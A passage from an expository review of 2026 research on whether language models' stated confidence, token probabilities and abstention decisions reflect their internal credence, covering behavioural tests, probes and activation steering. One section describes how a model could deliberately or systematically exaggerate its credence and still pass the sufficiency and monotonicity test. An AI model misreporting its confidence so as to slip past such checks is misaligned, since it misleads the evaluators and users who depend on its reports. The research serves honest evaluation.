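where λ(a) is the probability of action a, EU(a) is its expected utility given the agent's credence, and C is a strictly convex cost that depends on the whole set of probabilities. Without C, the agent would always take the best action. With one common choice of C, it follows the softmax formula, with expected utilities in place of logits. Another choice describes an agent that weighs utility against departing from a default policy, much as many developers train language models in post-training. The class also includes agents whose preferences vary for reasons that an observer can't see.

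The utility of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill but not on how the prompt describes the patient. Without this restriction, an observer could explain any action by saying that the agent prefers it when given that description.

If such an agent reports its true credence, its reports and choices must meet two conditions. One, which Yamin and colleagues call sufficiency, is that the agent's action gives no further information about the outcome to an observer who knows the reported probability. Suppose a model reports 0.3 for 100 patients, diagnoses heart disease in 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 25 of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 5 of the others do, the model's choices distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in every case could have done this only by luck. Sufficiency doesn't require calibration.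 If 25 patients in each group had the disease, the reports of 0.3 would be too low, but the model would still satisfy sufficiency.

The other condition, monotonicity, is that choices must move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With three possible actions, it isn't enough to check them one at a time, because a model may defer more often as its report rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and less often as it rises further. Let d(a) be how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The weighted average

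m(p) = Σ λ(a) × d(a)

must then never fall as p rises. The reason is that the agent prefers its own mix of actions at each credence. Take two credences p and p′, with mixes λ and λ′. Writing down that λ is at least as good as λ′ at p and that λ′ is at least as good as λ at p′, and adding the two inequalities, makes the costs cancel and leaves

(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0.

Since nobody knows a model's utilities, the researchers search for values of d between 0 and 1 that make m rise as steadily as possible. Imagine that a model makes the following choices:

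| Reported probability of disease | Clears the patient | Defers | Diagnoses the disease | m(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

The best values of d are 0 for clearing, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. With these values, the smallest step in m is 0.4, which is the model's monotonicity margin. A negative margin means that m falls at some step for every possible choice of d.

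Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can test nothing beyond sufficiency and monotonicity without opening the model or assuming its utilities. Any agent of the kind they describe meets both conditions if it reports truthfully. Conversely, if a model meets both, one can construct an agent that behaves identically and whose credence is the reported number. A theorem from convex analysis implies that any monotone pattern of choices is optimal under some convex cost C, though C may not be strictly convex. The constructed agent uses only the reported probability, and sufficiency ensures that it still reproduces every statistical relationship between reports, actions and outcomes.

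### Reports and diagnoses in four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used probability models built by an expert in pediatrics. They ran 200 cases per task, five times each.

A prompt might describe a male inpatient aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. In one conversation, the researchers asked the model for the probability of disease. In another, they asked whether it could make a decision and which decision it would make if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first of these two questions as deferral. Asking people about their beliefs can change their later choices, and using separate conversations avoids this.

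All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The researchers gauged how much information was missing from the reports by training a statistical model to predict the disease, first from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the action together.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action | 95% interval | Average monotonicity margin |
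|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 0.074 |

On average, the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues conclude, but the gains from adding the action vary greatly between tasks. On heart disease, adding the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 18% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1. On diabetes, it made almost no difference for these three but reduced the error by about 30% for Llama. The gain was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairings.

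Monotonicity held up better, with a margin that was clearly positive in nine pairings and compatible with zero in six. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition, though only slightly, with a margin of −0.011. Llama on the crying task had the largest monotonicity margin, 0.266, but did worst on the other condition, because its actions carried the most information that its reports lacked.

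A model can fail the sufficiency test without withholding anything, because its reports are noisy. When the researchers repeated the same question, a model's reported probability typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose a model's credence is 0.4 for some patients and 0.6 for others, and its reports scatter around these values. It will sometimes report 0.5 for patients in both groups. Among those patients, it will diagnose disease more often in the group for which its credence is higher, and if its credences carry any information, that group will also be ill more often. The diagnosis then helps to predict the disease even though the model's reports match its credences on average. Smolin and Wilder's latent credence accounts for this noise.

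Miscalibration, by contrast, doesn't explain the failures. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reported probabilities, all 16 pairings still failed, most by a larger amount than before. The increase may come partly from the recalibration method, which loses some information by merging neighbouring probabilities.

### What a passing model could still hide

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its credence and still pass. An unsophisticated agent can also pass if it exaggerates by a fixed rule. Suppose a model reports 0.6 when its credence is 0.3, 0.8 when it is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 0.7. The model still has the same credence for any two patients with the same report, so its action adds no information beyond the report. Higher reports still go with higher credences, so its choices remain monotone. The model therefore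 passes both conditions while overstating its credence by up to 0.3.

This is again because the model's utilities are unknown. If the exaggerating model diagnoses disease whenever its credence is above 0.5, it does so whenever its report is above 0.8. An honest model that is more reluctant to diagnose, with a threshold of 0.8, would behave the same way. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to know how bad the model considers a wrong diagnosis, which is why some experiments on abstention set an explicit penalty for wrong answers.

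Because the utilities can be chosen freely, a model could also satisfy monotonicity by diagnosing disease less often as its reported probability rose. Utilities that favour wrong diagnoses would fit that behaviour. A model that chose at random and reported random numbers would pass too, because monotonicity only rules out changes in the wrong direction, and its rate of diagnosis would not change with its reported probability. The strict version of the test, which requires a positive margin, excludes random choices but still allows utilities that favour wrong diagnoses.

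The test is therefore much better at detecting missing information than at measuring exaggeration. A failure shows that the reported number, at least as the researchers collected it, leaves out some information about the outcome that guides the model's choices. But neither result gives an evaluator a credence to subtract from a stated 90% to measure how much the model exaggerated.

### Probed beliefs, stated beliefs and moves in games

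In games, researchers can specify what each outcome is worth and calculate which move a given belief supports. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probe readings, stated beliefs and moves in three kinds of game, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds. The others are a 20-card version of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one player who doesn't know a secret word.

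The researchers trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from the activations just before the model chose its move. They also asked the model about these facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five kinds of hidden fact. The exception was the secret word, for which they compared activations with the model's representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe.

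Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.7 that the opponent will play A. If A earns the model 8 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 4 and 6, then A is worth 6.2 points on average and B only 4.6, so A is the best reply to the probed belief. Sobotka and colleagues calculated such replies in 1,000 games and found that in about 95% of the games, the replies would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random moves. Best replies to its stated beliefs would also have earned more than its own play.

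The 95% figure overstates the gap because the researchers compared a single best reply with the model's full distribution over moves. A model that chose the better move 99% of the time would still count as earning less than the best reply. They report that the conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most probable move.

It is also doubtful that the models were ignoring a credence. The researchers drew payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one move is better whatever the opponent does. A model needs no belief about the opponent to play those games well, so if it chooses the worse move, it can't be misusing such a belief. A linear predictor given only the game's history also estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe reading may be little more than the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A. Sobotka and colleagues say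 that their "internal beliefs" are the most accurate information a linear probe can recover, and that they don't assume the model uses it.

They tested whether the models used the probed belief by shifting the activations along the probe's direction. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against the corresponding opponent in around 70% of trials (chance was 50%). In poker, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance. Writing the probed belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

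A model may also make good moves without an accurate belief. In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues gave models an opponent of one of two types and varied how many steps of inference the models needed to identify the type. The larger models chose the best reply to the true type most often in the version where the type was hardest to read with probes. The researchers suggest that in this version the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without representing the type.

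Some choices depended on a move's label rather than on beliefs or payoffs. The models often gave the best reply to the probed belief a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. The bias followed the letter rather than the order in which the prompt listed the moves. An observer who inferred credences from these choices alone would conclude that the model was surer about its opponent whenever the best move was labelled A. Swapping the labels at random would expose this bias, but only because the researchers knew to look for it. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and moves mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

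## Do stated confidence and abstention draw on the same internal signal?

If a model states 90% confidence in an answer and then declines to give that answer to a user, its statement and its choice suggest different credences. Stated confidence and abstention may depend on separate internal signals, or the model may use different rules to turn a single signal into a number and a decision. The model's outputs can show how often the two agree, but not why. To find out why, researchers change the model's activations and observe which outputs change.

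### Adding a direction to the activations

In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. To build one for confidence, she records the activations at one layer on questions where the model seems confident and on others where it doesn't, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, confident) − mean(h, unconfident).

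She then replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α moves them towards the confident side, and a negative α moves them away. If the model abstains less as α rises, something along that direction affects its decisions to abstain. A probe alone can't establish this, because it may pick up information the model never uses.

Any large change to the activations might disrupt a model, so researchers also need control directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction learned from right and wrong answers had a significant effect on a model's outputs, while a random direction and one at right angles to the learned one did not. In all six models, the learned direction's effect was at least four percentage points larger than that of the direction at right angles. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that steering is not equally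 reliable everywhere. Even when steering works, the vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, and confidence may be only one of them.

### Four phases of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether confidence drives abstention. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, each with four options. One question asked who won a 2010 engineering award, and the options were three people and "Golden Gate". The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

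In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it using 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and had it state its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose on 56.6% of the questions. The recalibrated token probability from the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%, and a rise of 10 percentage points made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

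However, much of the variation remained unexplained. Token probability alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. GPT-4o also gained little accuracy by abstaining so often, since it still answered only 69.1% of the remaining questions correctly. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

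In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. They built the steering vector from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

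Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1% of the effect of steering to a shift of probability between abstaining and the real options, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They concluded that steering mainly changed the model's confidence rather than its decision rule.

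The steering results are strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but the 67.1% figure doesn't show that it represents credence. The intermediate quantity was the change in

m = (highest probability of a real option) − (probability of abstaining).

Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. This means m, the supposed cause of abstention, was a finer-scale measure of the decision itself. The researchers had also chosen the 50 questions for the steering vector by the size of m, so the vector may encode a tendency to pick the abstention option as well as any confidence in the answers. A more informative test would leave out the abstention option, rescale the other four probabilities to sum to 1, and check whether steering still made the leading answer more probable.

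In the fourth phase, the prompt set a threshold T between 0 and 100% and told the model to answer only if its confidence was higher. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T = 1.80 × (token probability in %) − 97.6,

ignoring a small effect of difficulty. At a recalibrated token probability of 80%, this gives about 46%. If GPT-4o followed the instruction exactly, its credence in such answers would be 0.46, not 0.80. It may instead have been more cautious than the instruction required, which the experiment can't rule out.

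With the same prompt, Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. An evaluator who inferred Gemma's credence from its responses to the threshold would therefore get very different results depending on the wording.

### Two predictors of one decision

Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict abstention even when they controlled for the other. This held in all four models, in both the second and fourth phases. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its extra contribution to predicting abstention is unlikely to come from better information about which answers were right.

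The researchers looked for a common source in Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. Linear probes on these activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence (an R² of 0.39) and 58% of the variance in the recalibrated token probability. Most of this explained variance was not shared between the two measures. The activations added 0.27 to the R² for stated confidence beyond what token probability explained, and 0.45 to the R² for token probability beyond what stated confidence explained. Once the activations were included, neither measure appreciably improved predictions of the other.

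Kumaran and colleagues conclude that token probability and stated confidence are both "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation. The result for token probability is weak support for this, because the model computes the probabilities of its answer from the activations at that same token. A probe there should be able to recover much of the token probability whether or not the model represents its confidence. The 0.39 for stated confidence is stronger support, since the model stated its confidence later, in response to a different prompt. But the probes predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

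### A rating formed before anyone asks for it

A model could work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it could form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request.

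Steering at the line break nevertheless raised or lowered the confidence Gemma later stated, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model stored an assessment at the line break and retrieved it later. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer.

The researchers also swapped activations between questions. When they put the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, which makes it unlikely that the activations carried only the content of the answer.

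Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked certain tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt, the rating changed in about 21% of cases when the last token before it could not draw on the line break. It changed in about 10% when that token could not draw directly on the question and answer, which was no more than in a control. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect either, perhaps because the information also passed through the many tokens in between. They regard the stored assessment as the main route to the stated number, but not the only one. Similar tests gave broadly similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers.

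The stored assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities. The line-break activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%.

The same activations carry information about a later decision. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model endorsed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.481), while its earlier stated confidence reached 0.737 and a probe on the line-break activations reached 0.958. The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on these verdicts, but the gap suggests that the stated confidence leaves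 out much of what guides the verdict.

These experiments cast some doubt on the idea that stated confidence and abstention draw on the same signal. In the SimpleQA experiment, steering Gemma 3 27B just before it answered changed its abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points, but in the trivia experiment, steering at the equivalent point didn't change its stated confidence. The experiments used different vectors and prompts, so the contrast isn't conclusive. The results may also differ because a model that can abstain instead of answering has to choose before it has an answer to assess.

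### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removed this difference in timing. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, before any mention of abstention. A later prompt showed the model its answer and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". The experiment used four sets of questions and eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. The models included GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

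For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC(later decision) − AUROC(correctness).

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt format. For recalibrated token probabilities, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

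A perfectly calibrated model could produce such a gap, as Kumaran recognises. Suppose a model states 0.8 for half of its answers and 0.5 for the rest, is right at exactly those rates, and withholds every answer at 0.5. Its stated confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.66, because some answers at 0.8 are wrong and half of those at 0.5 are right, so the gap is 0.34.

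Kumaran therefore removed from each measure the part that the other could predict linearly, and tested what was left. In the eight combinations of model and question set without reasoning, the median AUROCs were:

| What remained | Predicting the later decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

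Kumaran argues that stated confidence must contain a separate component for "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand by its answer. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither outcome, but it did predict the decision.

This doesn't follow if the model also acts on its noisy estimate. Suppose two answers have the same token probability, but noise makes the model's internal estimate 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. The model states those numbers, gives the first answer and withholds the second. After controlling for token probability, its stated confidence will then predict its decisions but not which answers are right. This matches the table without requiring a separate readiness to commit. In Kumaran's version of the noisy-estimate account, the model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold,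 so the noise should affect the decision.

We would also expect this pattern if the model's credence were miscalibrated, because its statements and decisions would then both track that credence more closely than they track the truth. By the belief-relative standard, the gap Kumaran found could even count in favour of the stated numbers. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be a confidence signal without being well calibrated.

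Higher stakes can make someone less ready to commit to an answer without changing their credence in it. A doctor who is 70% sure of a diagnosis may share it with a colleague but withhold it from a patient. An experimenter could announce a heavy penalty for wrong answers before asking a model for its confidence. If the stated confidence measures credence, it should stay the same while the model abstains more, but if it measures readiness to commit, it should fall.

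Gemma 4 31B's later decision whether to abstain depends closely on its internal state just after answering. On SimpleQA questions, a probe on its activations at that point predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The decision probe's readings fell into two groups, and the smaller group made up 15.7% of the total, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%.

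Kumaran then built one steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4. Kumaran removed the overlap and steered along what was left of each vector. Steering towards low confidence along the part specific to stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained. In Gemma 3, the similarity was about 0.80 at the most relevant layer, which left too little of either vector to test separately.

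### Stated confidence and accuracy at right angles

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal signal for stated confidence with one for accuracy, rather than one for abstention. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to solve questions from four sets and, in a separate prompt, to state how confident they were that they could solve each one. They trained one probe to predict how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe explained 85%, but the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

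Probes often differ in more than one direction, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional sets of directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets. They conclude that miscalibrated statements are a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a number.

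Two probe directions can be at right angles even when the signals they read are related. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second will have a cosine similarity of zero but give the same readings. Kumaran found a similarity of −0.01 in Gemma 4 between the directions for correctness and for the later decision whether to abstain, but this does not show that the two signals are unrelated. The model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so correctness and abstention were not independent.

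The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations instead of comparing probes, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 under the prompt that asked only for confidence, but fell to −0.63 under a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. These results are hard to reconcile with one fixed relationship between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

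Steering showed that the direction for stated confidence affects the number a model states. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% under a strong negative push and 86% under a strong positive one. Miao and Ungar then steered the model towards stating the accuracy probe's prediction for each question. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. This is useful to anyone who relies on the stated number but, as with the forecasting probe, better calibration doesn't show that the original statements misreported the model's credence.

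Other studies also describe the problem as a failure to express information the model has internally. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of model components and reports better calibration after intervening on them. A model that states almost the same number every time is leaving out information, but that information may not be a belief the model holds.

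### One state or two quantities?

Stated confidence and token probability could be partial readouts of one rich internal state, or they could measure two distinct quantities. Both readings may be true, because a list of thousands of activations can hold many quantities at once. A weather station's log, for example, contains both temperature and humidity, which are different quantities. So even if the internal state is richer than either readout, that doesn't show that it contains a single credence.

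If a model had a single credence, that one number would explain both the confidence it states and whether it abstains, apart from noise and the threshold for answering. The Gemma 4 results are evidence against that number being either stated confidence or token probability. Abstention responded to the part of the activations specific to stated confidence and to the part specific to token probability, so it seems to draw on both. The evidence for separate quantities is weaker in Gemma 3, where the two vectors largely coincided, and models may differ in this respect.

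The evidence best supports a partial overlap between the signals behind stated confidence and abstention. An evaluator who uses abstention to measure credence can therefore expect it to agree somewhat with stated confidence, but a mismatch could come from a signal the two don't share. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of two answers and withholds only the one with the lower token probability. The evaluator might conclude that the model exaggerated its confidence in that answer, but the 80% may accurately report one internal signal while the decision to abstain also depended on a second. Whether the mismatch is a reporting error depends on which signal is the model's credence.

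Researchers could measure the overlap by steering a model just after its answer until its stated confidence fell by 0.2, then checking how much more often it abstained. They would compare this increase with the difference in abstention rates between unsteered answers whose stated confidence differed by 0.2. If the steered effect were much smaller, most of the ordinary link between stated confidence and abstention would have to come from something other than the steered direction.

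## How often do the measures disagree?

Two measures can differ in level, in how they rank cases and in the decision they imply. Suppose a model states confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 in three answers, and its token probabilities for them are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Each token probability is 0.20 below the stated confidence, but the ranking is the same. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above two thirds. The model should then give all three answers according to its stated confidences, but withhold the last according to its token probabilities. If the token probabilities were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 instead, the average level would match and both measures would imply giving every answer, but the rankings would be opposite.

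If one readout is higher than another by a steady amount, the choice between them changes the size of any measured reporting error, but an evaluator who knew which scale was right could convert one into the other. Rescaling can't fix a disagreement in ranking, where the readouts differ on which answers the model is surer of. How often the readouts lead to different decisions depends on the threshold, so such disagreements can be rare even when the levels are far apart.

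Large gaps between the measures' averages are easy to find. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little to no rank correlation between stated confidence and token probability when Llama3-70B and Aya23 translated text.

### An audit of three readouts

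Ghosh and colleagues made one of the fullest comparisons and fixed their hypotheses and pass criteria in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one of them a base model. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six groups: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure subjects, difficult short factual questions, grade-school arithmetic, easier mathematics problems, and harder mathematics problems. They compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt.

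When results were pooled across models and questions, stated confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Stated confidence was also nearly uncorrelated with answer frequency, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Answer frequency and the probe agreed moderately in most combinations of model and question group. But the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would vary in meaning, so some of that agreement came from the training.

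The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83 when the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for each combination. Recalibration pulls both scores towards the combination's success rate, so both become high for easy questions and low for hard ones. Pooling the results can then produce a strong correlation even if the scores are unrelated within every combination, so the rise doesn't show that they agree about individual answers. Ghosh and colleagues also attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty.

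### Stating 90 and then passing

The models' own reports also disagreed with one another. Ghosh and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose whether to answer or pass under the scoring rule above. The rank correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and choices, and 0.247 between labels and choices. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the three as measures of one stable quantity.

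Under the scoring rule, a risk-neutral agent with credence p in its answer expects 3p − 2 points for answering and none for passing, so it will answer whenever p is above two thirds. At a credence of 0.9, it would give up an expected 0.7 points by passing. Yet models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases and passed in 26.8% of those, or about 3,500.

If the models had reported their credences accurately and maximised their expected scores, they would not have made those choices. Passing with a credence of 0.9 makes sense only if a wrong answer is at least nine times as bad as a right one is good, and the rule makes it only twice as bad. The numbers may be higher than the models' credences, or the models may not have followed the rule. The second explanation is quite plausible for models this small, so the passes don't establish that their credences were below two thirds.

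The numbers also varied too little to track another score closely, since about 87% of them were 90 or higher.

### The best calibration and the worst discrimination

On the 842 test questions for which all three measures were available, stated confidence nevertheless had a lower ECE than answer frequency, though only half its resolution, and the probe fell in between:

| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
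|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Answer frequency | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Lower values are better for every measure except resolution. To measure stated confidence, Ghosh and colleagues assigned each of the five labels a fixed probability and then recalibrated the results. Suppose, for one model and question group, answers labelled "certain" are right 31% of the time and those labelled "mostly guessing" are right 26% of the time. Recalibration turns the labels into 0.31 and 0.26. Both figures match how often those answers are right, so ECE is close to zero, but a user can hardly tell which answers to trust.

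Assigning all 842 answers a confidence of 28%, the overall success rate, would have produced a Brier score of 0.202, so the stated confidences did carry some information. Answer frequency probably had a worse ECE because ten samples give a coarse score that is often near 0 or 1. It still had a better Brier score because it separated correct from incorrect answers well enough to outweigh its worse calibration.

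Because of the recalibration, the low ECE is not evidence that the original labels were well calibrated, let alone that they matched the models' credences.

### Where the disagreements fell

Ghosh and colleagues also split the scores at 0.5 to sort the disagreements into types. In the preregistered analysis of 831 questions, 90 had low stated confidence but high answer frequency, and nine had the reverse. In a follow-up with 842 questions, the counts were 86 and nine. The models therefore appear to have understated their confidence far more often than they overstated it.

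Apparent hedging outnumbered apparent exaggeration 90 cases to nine, largely because of the cutoff. In eight of nine combinations of model and question group, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5, so exaggeration could not be detected there. All the cases of apparent hedging came from two combinations, and all those of apparent exaggeration came from one.

Without the cutoff, the difference between stated confidence and answer frequency averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114, so gaps of about 0.1 were common in both directions. Question length, dates, other digits and the number of people or things mentioned did not predict the gap, contrary to the prediction that disagreements would follow such features consistently across models and question groups.

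A probe that agrees with answer frequency may only be detecting that a question is of a kind that produces varied answers. The researchers trained a text-only classifier on word frequencies in the questions, giving more weight to rare words. In nine of the 11 factual-recall combinations with valid probes, this classifier predicted variation among the sampled answers at least as well as the probe did at the first layer where it became informative. Probes at deeper layers did better, and the best probe outperformed the text classifier in all 11 combinations, though choosing the best of 21 depths makes the probes look somewhat stronger than they are.

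### How noise lowers a correlation

Two readouts of the same credence can correlate weakly if either is noisy. If the errors are random and independent, the expected correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two readouts. A readout's reliability is the correlation between two equally noisy measurements made with it. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be only about 0.47.

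This applies roughly to the Qwen results. If the numbers and labels are equally noisy measures of one quantity, their correlation of 0.126 estimates the reliability of each. Even if that quantity correlated perfectly with a noiseless probe, each measure's correlation with the probe would be only √0.126, or about 0.35. On the same assumptions, the observed correlation of 0.086 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.24. Correcting for noise in the probe would raise that estimate further.

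This correction is only illustrative, because the formula is not designed for rank correlations, and a habit of stating 90 or more is not random error. But it shows why 0.086 can't be taken as the true strength of the relationship, since the measurements may be too poor to reveal one. A single stated number with a reliability of 0.126 is also little use for judging whether a particular statement exaggerates the model's credence.

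However, random errors that average out can't explain a difference between the measures' averages. If stated confidence is 40 points above token probability on average, taking more samples will only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Noise should matter less in the most capable models, which Smolin and Wilder found to be far more consistent.

### Identical answers, different prompts

A readout can also change systematically with the measurement procedure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held fixed each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was judged correct. They changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 settings. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so an answer of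 two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

The score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a short guess and a probability. A stated confidence of 0.75 would be 0.60 above the first average but only 0.02 above the second. An evaluator who treated token probability as credence could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same stated confidence, depending on the prompt, and any faithfulness score based on token probability would also change.

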